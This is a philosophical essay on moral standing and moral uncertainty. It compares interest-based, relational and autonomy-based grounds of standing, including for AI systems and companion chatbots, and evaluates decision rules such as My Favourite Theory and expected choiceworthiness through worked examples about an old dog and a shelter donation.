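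Delon asks people to consider every relevant factor, and allows partiality only when it is reasonable. Someone may favour her own cat because relationships like theirs contribute to the good of both, but she may not discount a mouse's pain because mice disgust her. This rules out some bad reasons for treating animals differently, but Delon offers no formula for conflicts, so his view doesn't settle how much of the shelter's money the woman's relationship justifies spending.

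Mosakas argues that consciousness is necessary for moral status, and that either sentience or sapience (the higher intelligence that persons have) is sufficient for it. But he also thinks relationships can give intrinsic moral worth to things without consciousness, for example through their symbolic value, so a robot that feels nothing could still deserve some protection. He prefers this hybrid to a theory based only on properties because it fits people's moral judgments better, and it avoids the problems of a theory based only on relationships.

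His distinction between status and worth is useful, but it raises the question of whether the relational part concerns standing at all. By Delon's test, something can be valuable in its own right even if no one could act for its sake. If a robot with symbolic value is like the *Mona Lisa*, destroying it might be wrong without wronging the robot. In that case, the hybrid covers everything that deserves moral consideration, but only one of its two parts is about standing. Someone using it for the old dog should therefore be careful about adding R to I as though both measured the same thing.

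### Keeping both views for different purposes

A pragmatic proposal from the debate over social robots is to treat the two views as ways of deliberating rather than as rival theories. On this proposal, people should choose between them according to the practical problem they face.

Looking for morally relevant properties is most useful when people with different outlooks have to agree on rules. The members of a research ethics board may share no moral theory, but nearly all of them accept that pain matters, so sentience is a good basis for rules about animal experiments. Relational thinking is more useful for examining and changing one's own values. It draws attention to habits such as naming a pet, which can make people less willing to harm it. It might also help surgeons decide whether they could regard a capable robot as a fellow surgeon, a question that a list of properties may not settle.

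When the two approaches conflict, the person deliberating chooses between them according to her aim. If she needs a common rule, she should look for properties that almost everyone involved accepts as important. If she wants to criticise society or improve her own outlook, she should reflect on relationships. The two approaches can also be used one after the other, because reflection on relationships may later persuade policymakers to change which properties they treat as important.

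This division of labour is principled, but both sides must make a concession. Relational theorists must stop denying that properties matter, and interest-based theorists must accept that a property such as sentience gives reasons only in light of a person's own values and roles. The second concession is serious, because a man who doesn't care whether dogs suffer might then have no reason to spare them.

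Some decisions, such as the hospital's rule for its last intensive care bed, also involve both kinds of problem. The woman with the old dog has no group to satisfy, so under the proposal she would presumably reflect on her relationship with the dog. That might help her understand what she would lose by letting it die, but she would still have to weigh that loss against the needs of the shelter dogs.

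### More than two grounds

A theory that combines grounds can include more than interests and relationships. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that welfare and autonomy can each confer moral standing. By autonomy he means, roughly, the ability to govern one's own life through rational reflection.

He starts from the philosopher Warren Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity and the morality of respect. The morality of humanity concerns promoting the welfare of others, including animals. The morality of respect concerns the authority of rational agents to direct their own lives, even when they choose badly. The two are overlapping sets of obligations, not rival theories. A human adult comes under both, while a dog probably comes only under the morality of humanity.

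Mogensen then imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgments about what is worth doing, understands her situation and acts on her conclusions. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. He thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, and nothing in the description implies that she has any feelings.

The argument that Artemis has no welfare depends on the idea that something can be good for a person only if it can move her emotionally. Most major theories of welfare fit this idea, including those based on pleasure, happiness and, on Mogensen's reading, the satisfaction of desires. Mogensen supports the idea with the example of a lawyer who sincerely believes that a small town near his family would suit him best, but who becomes glum whenever he visits. The lawyer seems to be wrong about what is good for him. If Artemis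 has no feelings about anything, nothing can be good or bad for her on this account.

A critic might reply that a being without feelings would have no reason to act. Mogensen cites Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he finds, who doesn't enjoy it or expect any good to come of it. The urge causes his behaviour but doesn't make it sensible. Quinn says the man lacks a belief that he is doing something good, while Declan Smithies says he lacks a felt desire. Mogensen thinks either would be enough to make the behaviour sensible, and Artemis can have the belief.

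Artemis could therefore merit respect although she has no interests in DeGrazia's sense, and even if she had no ties to anyone. Some philosophers will reject the argument's first step because they hold that achievement or knowledge can benefit a person whatever she feels. Others hold that autonomy requires consciousness, a possibility Mogensen takes seriously. Either objection could mean that Artemis's case should be judged by experience or welfare after all, but neither shows that respecting a person's choices is just a way of promoting her welfare.

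The two grounds also can't always be combined by adding them together. Suppose a competent patient refuses an operation that would clearly benefit her. Concern for her welfare favours operating, but respect for her autonomy forbids it. If the doctors added the two, a large enough benefit would justify operating against her will, which most people would reject. Autonomy seems to limit what others may do for her good. It might also explain, better than present interests do, why the earlier wishes of a permanently unconscious patient still carry weight.

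Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, defend a similar ground with a political purpose. They begin with John Rawls's view that anyone with two capacities, or "moral powers", counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. The first is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person in this sense. They don't think current systems have these powers or that future ones will develop them spontaneously.

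Their case rests on the role that the idea of a person plays in a liberal society. Citizens disagree deeply about religion, philosophy and the nature of the mind, so Rawls wants a standard of membership that doesn't depend on settling those disputes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that adding a requirement of sentience would bring one of them back in. They discuss four responses to the possibility of artificial persons:

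- Add the requirement anyway and exclude them.
- Abandon Rawls's conception of the person.
- Give them the same rights and duties as humans.
- Accept them as persons but work out afresh what humans and artificial persons would owe one another.

They tentatively favour the last, because artificial persons might differ from humans in what keeps them in existence, what makes one of them the same individual over time, and why they cooperate.

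This combination limits each ground to certain questions. Rawls's two moral powers determine who counts in questions of political justice, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether sentience matters elsewhere. The old dog lacks those powers, but it can still have a claim to relief from pain. Assigning grounds to separate questions is less ad hoc than adding up every consideration that seems relevant, though it doesn't settle cases where a citizen's political claims compete with an animal's suffering.

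Each new candidate ground increases the number of theories that an uncertain person may have to consider. With two possible grounds, there are three ways for at least one to be real, with three there are seven, and with four there are fifteen. If the grounds add up, she doesn't have to go through every combination. She can multiply each ground's score by her credence that it is real, as the woman did with 0.70 and 0.55, add the results, and subtract the overlap she expects. The shortcut fails if autonomy rules an option out instead of lowering its score, or if a relationship counts only for beings that already have standing.

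## Acting on a single framework

With so many possible combinations, a person may prefer to act on a single framework, meaning one theory of moral standing and what it implies about treatment. She might choose the framework she thinks is most likely to be true, or the only one she thinks is usable in practice. She might also believe that her doubts don't affect what she ought to do, so that only the true framework counts. These reasons can lead to different choices. Someone who thinks interests are probably the ground of standing could still act on a relational framework when dealing with chatbots, because she has no way to find out what a chatbot feels.

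### Following the likeliest view

My Favourite Theory is the rule that a person should act on the moral theory in which they have the highest credence. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more elaborate version in 2014. The woman with the old dog has a credence of 0.6 in the interest-based view, which ranks the shelter first, so under this rule she gives the shelter the whole sum.

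Many people already deal with moral doubt this way. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory requires. The rule also needs no common scale, because the woman only has to know which view she finds more likely and which option that view ranks first. She can therefore drop the assumption that a point means the same in both columns of her table.

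That is an advantage because moral theories rarely state how their values compare with those of rival theories. For example, total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, and average utilitarians want the highest average. If one unit of average well-being is worth the same as one unit of total well-being, the average view will count for almost nothing in most choices. Gustafsson thinks any other exchange rate looks arbitrary.

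Gustafsson and Torpman also claimed that the rule protects people from "value pumps", series of choices that leave a person worse off by her own standards. If she instead chose whichever of two options was more likely to be right, and had three equally likely theories, she might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, just as a majority can when people vote on pairs of options. Someone could then charge her a small fee for each swap until she was back to her original option with less money. Acting on one theory avoids this, provided that the theory's own rankings aren't circular.

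*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes two faults in the simple rule as fairly easy to mend. One arises when the favourite theory ranks the options equally. Suppose two clinics would relieve the dog's pain equally well at the same price, but only one lets the woman stay with it. If the interest-based view ranks the clinics equally, the simple rule allows either, although the relational view favours the one where she can stay and nothing counts against that choice. Gustafsson and Torpman's version lets her consult her next most likely theory in such a case.

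The other fault arises when two theories tie for first place. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a man evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version prevents this by barring him from acting on whichever of the tied theories he violated most recently.

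A more serious objection is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. If the woman divides her money instead of sending it all to the shelter, she gives up one point on the interest-based view and gains six on the relational view. Under My Favourite Theory, she should still send it all to the shelter. That would be true even if her credence in the interest-based view were only 0.51 and leaving the dog untreated were a terrible betrayal on the relational view.

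MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the objection with a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets all of it, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets all of it, she survives with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, each survives with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

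| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is at most two points worse than the best option, while either alternative could be about 50 points worse. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Susan should split it. My Favourite Theory never recommends splitting, whatever her credences, because neither moral theory she is considering ranks it first.

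Gustafsson replies to such objections that nobody can say one theory has more at stake than another without an exchange rate between them. This reply is weak in Susan's case, because Anne's welfare counts in the same way on both theories, which gives them a common unit. It is stronger in the old dog case, where the common scale is only an assumption. Without that assumption, the woman can't say that six points on the relational view outweigh one on the interest-based view.

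### How to count theories

My Favourite Theory also depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose the woman realises that her interest-based view covers two possibilities. She has a credence of 0.35 that a dog's interests lie in pleasure and the absence of pain, and a credence of 0.25 that they lie in getting what it wants. Both still rank the shelter first, and nothing about either dog or shelter has changed.

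| How she counts her theories | Her favourite | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Interests 0.6, relationships 0.4 | Interests | Sends the shelter everything |
| Pleasure 0.35, preferences 0.25, relationships 0.4 | Relationships | Pays for the full treatment |
| Pleasure 0.35, preferences 0.25, shared history 0.2, present role in the family 0.2 | Pleasure | Sends the shelter everything |

In the second row, she pays for the full treatment although she is still 60 per cent confident that the shelter is the better choice. In the third, she has also divided the relational view, and the rule selects the shelter again. It is hard to trust a rule whose result changes twice because she has drawn finer distinctions, especially as careful people tend to draw more of them.

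One way to avoid this problem is to choose the option most likely to be right, a rule known as My Favourite Option. She then chooses the shelter however she divides her theories. But this rule can lead people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and like My Favourite Theory, it ignores how much is at stake.

Gustafsson and Torpman preferred to keep their rule and add a principle for counting theories. They proposed that two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain that she will never face a situation in which they require different things. The woman can't be certain of this for the pleasure and preference versions, because the vet might one day offer a sedative that would keep the dog content but stop it doing anything it wants to do. The two versions therefore count as separate theories, and if the relational view still counts as one theory, she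 should pay for the treatment. The principle removes the arbitrariness from the counting, but the odd result remains.

MacAskill and colleagues show how odd such results can be. Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. She has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. Her remaining credence is in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She isn't sure how much more they matter, so she divides this credence equally among 98 versions, with 0.01 in each. All of them favour the equal distribution, but they differ in a few rare cases and so count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is therefore the single theory in which she has the most credence, and under the rule she must choose the larger total, although she is 98 per cent sure that this is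 wrong.

Gustafsson replies that the example must rely on one of two ideas. One is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, which leads back to circular choices. The other is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there must be some correct way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory could use it. He adds that a theory which needs an arbitrary number may deserve less credence anyway. The point about grouping is fair, but Gustafsson and Torpman's own principle keeps the versions apart, so My Favourite Theory would need a better principle.

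In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that the content of moral theories should determine how far a person can compare and combine them. Gustafsson quotes a coarser version of My Favourite Theory that Tarsney bases on this idea. Under this version, the donor first combines theories as far as their content makes them comparable, then acts on the most plausible resulting group. If the pleasure and preference versions are comparable with each other but not with the relational view, they form a group with a credence of 0.6. Both rank the shelter first, so she sends it the money.

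This handles the split well, but the result now depends on whether the relational view belongs in the group too. The woman's table puts both views on one scale, and if she accepts that scale, all her theories form a single group with a credence of 1. She would then average across them and divide the money. Tarsney's rule therefore limits her to a single framework only when the theories can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues add that if no two of Tracy's theories were comparable, each would be its own group and utilitarianism would win again.

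### Gustafsson's second thoughts

By 2022 Gustafsson had concluded that people should reject My Favourite Theory. His new argument against it does not require comparing theories, so it avoids the weakness he saw in the objection about stakes.

Suppose the woman is evenly divided between the two views and is about to read a new book on the subject. She knows it will raise her credence in one view to 0.6 and lower her credence in the other to 0.4, but she can't tell which way it will go. She will then have to choose between a bold option and a cautious one. The bold option will score 5 on the view the book supports and 1 on the other. The cautious option will score 4 on both.

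Under My Favourite Theory, she will choose the bold option of whichever view the book supports. The book has a 0.6 chance of supporting the true view, so if interests are the ground, this plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. Always choosing the cautious option would score 4. The sums are the same if relationships are the ground. She therefore knows before opening the book that her rule commits her to a plan that is worse than always choosing the cautious option on both views, each judged by its own standard.

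Gustafsson gives a longer case in which chance alone decides what is at stake, and the rule fails there too. This answers the objection that it may seem contrived for her choice to depend on what the book says. In the original case, she could also avoid the problem by settling on the cautious plan beforehand and sticking to it. But then she would have to ignore what she learned from the book, and it is unclear why she should follow her earlier opinion over her later one.

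The argument doesn't show which rule she should follow instead. Gustafsson finds that several other rules that avoid comparing theories fail in the same way. Maximising expected moral value, which means averaging across theories by credence, passes the test if she keeps the same exchange rate between theories throughout. But he still suspects that any such rate is arbitrary. He leaves open whether averaging is the best approach anyway or whether it is irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory. He admits that the second possibility is little help to someone who is already unsure.

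### Whether moral doubt matters at all

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman would object to this search for a rule. According to MacAskill and colleagues, the two hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how likely she thinks each theory is. On this view, if interests are the ground of standing, the woman ought to do whatever the interest-based view requires, even if she is nearly certain that it is false. She would still be acting on a single framework, but it may not be the one she thinks most likely to be true.

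The position fits some judgments well. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend escape from slavery out of compassion, although he is convinced that doing so is wrong. He seems to act well, and his mistaken moral beliefs seem irrelevant. Conversely, Harman argues that a false moral belief doesn't excuse wrongdoing. In her view, a person who believes that a wrong action is required cares too little about the features that make it wrong. A farmer's certainty that pigs don't matter doesn't make him blameless.

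Weatherson's best-known objection to weighing up moral theories concerns motives. A good person cares about relieving the dog's pain or standing by an old companion, but someone who weighs up theories seems to care about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, which Weatherson regards as a kind of fetish.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can care both about her dog and about whether she is acting wrongly. It would be strange to care about the dog only because a theory required it, but a person who loved her dog and did not care whether she was acting wrongly would also be missing something, since she would have no motive to change when she discovered a mistake. They also note that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or unfair. The woman's doubt can take that form, because she may be afraid of betraying a companion or of being callous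 towards the shelter dogs, rather than of doing wrong in the abstract.

Harman's point about blame is harder to dismiss, though it applies mainly to confident, careless people. Susan has considered all the evidence about the chimpanzee and still can't decide. MacAskill and colleagues say that she deserves praise for avoiding a serious wrong, and that one can judge how well she acts on her beliefs separately from whether they are true. The same distinction also explains how Huckleberry Finn can do the right thing while going against his own moral judgment.

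Critics of moral hedging also warn of a regress. If the woman needs a rule for doubts about morality, she may need another for doubts about that rule, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues answer that nobody has doubts at every level. The same difficulty arises for anyone who is unsure what makes a choice rational, so it gives no special reason to ignore moral doubt.

There are also direct arguments that moral doubt matters. Tarsney starts from the idea that what it is rational for a person to do depends on her beliefs about how much her options are really worth, which include her moral beliefs. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan must decide which patient gets a drug, and she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she will think about chimpanzees after years of reflection. Paying seems sensible, but if only the true moral theory mattered, she ought never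 to pay, because whichever theory is true, the best course is to give the drug to the right patient and keep the $5.

In another of their examples, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She thinks it would be wrong if chickens are persons in the morally important sense, but she isn't sure whether they are. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally. Almost everyone agrees that she should take doubt about the facts into account. If she should ignore doubt about morality, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat the chicken, which is hard to believe.

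Weatherson and Harman could accept much of this by distinguishing two senses of "ought". They correctly insist that what would be right for the old dog doesn't depend on the woman's credences. But she also has to decide what to do without knowing what would be right. Telling her to follow the true theory doesn't help with that decision, because it gives her no reason to favour one of her frameworks over the other.

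### Choosing the framework one can apply

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh point out that people can observe relationships but not consciousness, which also suggests a practical reason to use only a relational framework, especially with machines.

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) use this reasoning to build a detailed proposal called RELATE. They accept that people can infer what animals feel from shared ancestry and similar nervous systems, but they think this inference fails for artificial systems, where they call the barrier to verifying consciousness "total". Theories that require proof of inner states will therefore exclude every current AI system. Meanwhile, people are forming strong attachments to these systems, and no rules deal with the consequences. Pasandi and Pasandi don't claim that any current system is conscious.

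Pasandi and Pasandi propose four principles. The first is that moral consideration comes from relationships, not from verified inner properties. The second is that it should be in proportion to a system's capacity to reflect, connect, adapt and keep a relationship going. The third is that it comes in degrees, and the fourth is that it must take account of the energy and materials the system consumes. They then sort interactions with AI into four tiers.

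| Tier | Typical case | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 0: tool use | A calculator or search engine | Ordinary duties of designers to users |
| 1: instrumental relation | A system that learns a user's preferences | Telling users how it adapts to them |
| 2: affective relation | A chatbot that remembers users and responds to their moods | Holding designers responsible for the attachments that result |
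| 3: deep bond | A companion app such as Replika | Graduated moral consideration |

Pasandi and Pasandi apply the tiers to LaMDA, a conversational system that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared sentient in 2022 after months of talking to it. Google rejected the claim. They think both sides asked only whether LaMDA was conscious and overlooked how daily conversation with it had made the idea so convincing. They place the case in tier 2 and hold the designers responsible for the features that encouraged Lemoine's attachment.

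This is a sensible way to think about what companies owe their users, but almost everything in the table protects people. Even at tier 3, Pasandi and Pasandi base moral consideration on the imbalance of power between a product built to create attachment and a user who feels that attachment as real. That is a reason to treat the user well, but it doesn't show that the chatbot matters for its own sake. RELATE may be easy to apply partly because it answers a different question. If LaMDA had been able to suffer, holding its designers responsible for Lemoine's attachment would not have helped it. An AI system that sorted invoices and formed no bond with anyone would apparently stay in the lowest tier even if it were in constant distress.

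RELATE doesn't fully avoid the problem of hidden states either. Pasandi and Pasandi say a companion chatbot can take part in a relationship of give and take "at least performatively", but whether it does more than perform depends on what is happening inside it. The same problem would arise for Metz, since the solidarity he describes includes sympathy, and an observer can't see directly whether a machine has any.

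An interest-based view doesn't require proof of consciousness either. Pasandi and Pasandi cite Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who in 2023 compared AI systems with indicators drawn from leading theories of consciousness and found that no system of that time met the criteria but that some future ones might. Pasandi and Pasandi object that such a test can't settle whether a system is conscious until scientists know which theory is correct. In the meantime, a person can still raise or lower her credence, just as she can take more care with crabs if she thinks there is an even chance that they feel pain.

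The fact that a framework is easy to apply is poor evidence that it is true. A nurse can take a temperature more easily than she can detect an early cancer, but that doesn't make it more likely that her patient has a fever. If moral standing depends on feeling, and nobody can tell whether a chatbot feels, then nobody knows whether it has standing. It doesn't follow that standing must depend on something easier to observe.

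A relational theorist could answer that morality is meant to guide action, so a theory that nobody can follow must be defective. This objection has some force, but people often follow a theory indirectly, through signs and rules of thumb. An interest-based theorist might tell a hospital to handle every unresponsive patient gently, because the staff can follow that rule without settling who is conscious. Similarly, a regulator could use RELATE's tiers to protect users without deciding whether relationships ground moral standing.

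The practical argument doesn't apply to the old dog, because the woman can use either framework. A vet can assess the dog's pain, and she knows how long it has lived with her. With the companion chatbot, she can see the user's attachment more easily than any feelings the chatbot may have. But if she relied on the relational view alone for that reason, she would be acting as though her credence in it had risen from 0.4 to 1, when she has learned only that the interest-based view is harder to apply.

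## Weighting each framework by its probability

A person who wants to act on all her credences can let every framework count in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. A theory gives an option some choiceworthiness, which is how strongly the theory favours it. The option's expected choiceworthiness is the average across all the theories she takes seriously, with each theory weighted by her credence in it:

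EC(A) = p₁V₁(A) + p₂V₂(A) + … + pₙVₙ(A)

V₁(A) is the score that the first theory gives to option A, p₁ is her credence in that theory, and her credences add up to 1. Under the rule, she should choose the option with the highest total. For two theories, the total is the weighted average pI + (1 − p)R. The totals for the old dog case are as follows.

| Option | Interest-based view (0.6) | Relational view (0.4) | Total |
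|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment for the old dog | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Whole sum to the shelter | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Cheaper treatment and a smaller gift | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the money ranks highest when her credence in the interest-based view is between 0.5 and about 0.86. Below that range she should pay for the full treatment, and above it she should give all the money to the shelter.

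### The argument from ordinary risk

MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule by comparing moral doubt with ordinary risk. In their example, Julia is driving to work and could speed round a blind corner. She thinks nobody is likely to be crossing the road there, but if someone is, speeding would severely injure them. Slowing down would make her only a little late. Most people would tell her to slow down, because the size of the possible harm makes up for its low probability.

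Harry is choosing his dinner. He thinks animals probably don't matter morally. If they do matter, eating meat is a grave wrong, and he would enjoy the vegetarian dish only a little less. His choice has the same structure as Julia's, so anyone who thinks he may ignore the risk has to explain how his case differs from hers.

Moral uncertainty may differ from uncertainty about whether someone is crossing the road, because a true moral theory is necessarily true, while whether someone is crossing could have turned out either way. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit is also a matter of necessity, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should treat the ten possible digits as equally likely and pay up to 10 cents for the bet. People should handle doubt the same way whether it concerns biology or arithmetic, and it would be arbitrary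 to make morality the one exception.

Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, similarly imagine a pregnant woman who is 51 per cent confident that abortion is permissible, but who thinks that if it is wrong, it is akin to murder. People wouldn't ordinarily take a 49 per cent chance, or even a 20 per cent chance, of doing something that bad unless the alternatives were terrible too. Barry and Tomlin conclude that she shouldn't ignore the risk, but they don't recommend averaging. They propose comparing whole sets of options instead of single ones.

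The comparison with risk is therefore better evidence that moral doubt should affect what people do than that they should handle it by averaging. MacAskill and colleagues partly accept this, saying that if people should be more cautious about ordinary risks than a simple average implies, they should be equally cautious about moral risks.

### What a point is worth

The woman's totals depend on a point meaning the same in both columns, which neither view guarantees. If she multiplied every relational score by ten, the relational view would still rank the options in the same order, and the gaps between them would keep the same proportions. But the average would change greatly, because the relational scores would count for ten times as much.

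Let k be the number of interest points that one relational point is worth. The totals are then:

- Full treatment: 3 + 3.6k
- Whole sum to the shelter: 4.8 + 0.4k
- Cheaper treatment and a smaller gift: 4.2 + 2.8k

The shelter comes first if k is below 0.25, and the full treatment comes first if k is above 1.5. If k is between 0.25 and 1.5, she should divide the money. She therefore doesn't need an exact exchange rate, only some reason to think the rate falls within that range.

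Matching two theories' scales using a case on which they agree can produce inconsistent exchange rates, as MacAskill and colleagues show with utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty, who are the same age, nine more years each. On both theories, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so we might use the value of saving one as a shared unit. Suppose also that the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 9 on the utilitarian scale and 1 on the prioritarian scale, because the square root rises from 4 to 5. If they are 64, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is only about 0.54. One prioritarian point is therefore worth 9 utilitarian points in the first case and more than 16 in the second.

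People compare theories in this way all the time. For example, they easily understand the claim that killing animals is a much worse wrong if animals have the same rights as humans than if they don't. So it seems too strong to conclude, as some philosophers do, that such comparisons are never possible.

### Rates that come from the theories themselves

Tarsney's appeal to the content of moral theories can also supply an exchange rate between them. As MacAskill and colleagues describe his account, two theories can share a category of reasons. If one values pleasure and beauty, and the other values beauty and knowledge, the reasons to promote beauty should be equally strong on both unless something explains a difference.

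The woman's promise to repay a friend is a shared reason of this kind. Keeping it scores 10 points more than doing nothing on every theory she takes seriously, so she can measure the rest against that gap. On the relational view, the full treatment scores 9, just below keeping her promise, while on the interest-based view it has half that importance. On this account, her assumption about points amounts to the claim that promises matter equally on both views, which is quite plausible.

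A theory that accepts both grounds could also connect the two scales. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who doesn't know whether pleasure has value, or artistic and scientific achievement, or both, but knows how he would trade one against the other if both did. It seems reasonable for him to use the same rate to compare the theory that values only pleasure with the theory that values only achievement. The woman could do this too if she knows how she would weigh a dog's pain against years of companionship, supposing both counted. Another character, Beth, thinks pleasure and achievement would be impossible to compare even if both had value. Someone who thinks that about pain and companionship can't use a combined theory to connect the two scales.

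The main objection to shared reasons is that they can produce contradictory comparisons. Suppose one theory values a unit of pleasure as much as a unit of knowledge, a second values knowledge as much as beauty, and a third values a unit of beauty twice as much as a unit of pleasure. If every value keeps its strength from theory to theory, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that a person with these credences is irrational unless she has some belief that explains why a value is stronger on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this reply assumes what he needs to prove, since a sceptic about comparisons denies that she must have such a belief. The objection has less force against the woman, who has only two theories and compares them using one promise. It would apply to her if a second shared duty gave a different exchange rate between the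 theories.

Even a complete ranking of options may not show how much is at stake according to a theory. Another of MacAskill and colleagues' characters, Sophie, believes that everyone's welfare matters and that her relationships make the welfare of her family and friends matter more. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She may have decided that relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she should treat everyone as a brother, so strangers matter more than she thought. These two theories rank her options identically in every choice she could face, but more is at stake in each choice according to the second.

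MacAskill and colleagues explain this by treating choiceworthiness as a real quantity, like mass. Two universes could be alike except that everything in one was twice as heavy, and similarly two theories could differ only in how much everything matters. If so, comparisons between theories can be true or false. But a person still has to decide how likely each version of a theory is, and MacAskill and colleagues offer no method for this beyond the usual appeal to intuitions and arguments.

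When the rate is uncertain, the recommendation can also depend on which theory's scale is held fixed. Suppose the woman thinks a relational point is equally likely to be worth a quarter of an interest point or four interest points. If she keeps the interest scale fixed, a relational point is worth 2.125 interest points on average, and she should pay for the full treatment. If she keeps the relational scale fixed, an interest point is worth 2.125 relational points on average, and she should divide the money. To avoid this conflict, she has to know which of the two theories she is unsure about. Sophie could work this out from her reasons for changing her mind, but many people have no such history to draw on.

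### Working backwards from choices

Another approach constructs the rate between two theories from judgments about what a person should do when she is unsure between them. According to MacAskill and colleagues, the philosopher Jacob Ross suggested this approach and Stefan Riedener endorses it. If she should follow a theory to which she gives a probability of 0.1 over one to which she gives 0.9, then at least nine times as much must be at stake under the first.

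Suppose the woman compares only the full treatment and the shelter, and would be torn between them if her credence were 8/11 (about 0.73) in the interest-based view and 3/11 in the relational view. The shelter is better by 3 points on the interest-based view, and the treatment is better by 8 points on the relational view. Since 3 × 8/11 equals 8 × 3/11, a point must be worth the same on both views. She can then apply that rate to options she finds harder to judge, such as dividing the money.

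MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. Kate has a credence of 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries have strong duties to give to the very poor. It seems right for her to give because so much is at stake if Singer is correct, not the other way round. This is a good objection to the claim that such judgments make comparisons true. It is less damaging if the woman uses the judgments only to discover what she already thinks, as people learn how much they want something by asking what they would give up for it. But then the calculation can't correct the judgments she used to set the rate, which might be mistaken.

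### Giving every theory the same spread

If two theories can't be compared, a person could still put the theories' scores on a common scale without favouring either. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to theories that divide all options into two classes. They imagine someone with a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism and 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If Lockhart's method were applied to every possible option, telling a lie would be as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the first, so she couldn't lie to a murderer to save her family.

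Instead, they give every theory the same variance, a measure of how far a theory's scores spread around their average. To do this, a person subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. She then weights the new scores by her credences as before.

They give two arguments for this method. First, a theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on a decision, and it gains influence as its scores move away from that flat pattern. The standard deviation measures how far the scores have moved, so theories with the same standard deviation have what they call "equal say". The second argument starts from a voter's power to change the result of an election. They ask how much better the final choice becomes, by a theory's own standard, when a person's credence in that theory rises slightly.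 Only equal variance makes that gain the same for every theory.

Suppose the woman can choose only between the full treatment and the shelter. Their interest-based scores are 5 and 8. Each is 1.5 from the average of 6.5, so the new scores are −1 for the treatment and +1 for the shelter. The relational scores, 9 and 1, become +1 and −1 in the same way. The treatment's total is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, and the shelter's is 0.2. She should choose the shelter, although the treatment was ahead by 6.6 to 5.2 on the original scores.

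With two options, each theory that ranks one above the other gives its preferred option +1 and the other −1, however large the original gap between them. The method therefore always chooses the option preferred by the likelier view. Even if leaving the old dog untreated were a disaster on the relational view, the result would be the same. In such choices, the method shares My Favourite Theory's fault of ignoring how much is at stake.

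The method is more useful when there is a compromise. The table shows the totals for different sets of options.

| Options available | Full treatment | Shelter | Divided | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment or shelter | −0.20 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Treatment, shelter or dividing | −0.41 | 0.09 | 0.32 | – |
| Treatment, shelter or nothing | 0.68 | 0.43 | – | −1.12 |
| All four | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.68 | −1.42 |

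Dividing the money ranks first whenever it is an option, as it did with the original scores. The third row is more worrying. If she can't divide the money, she should choose the shelter when doing nothing isn't on the list and the full treatment when it is. It is odd that the presence of doing nothing should decide what happens to her dog, since both views rank it last and she doesn't intend to choose it. She can also nearly always do nothing, so it is hard to say which row describes her real situation.

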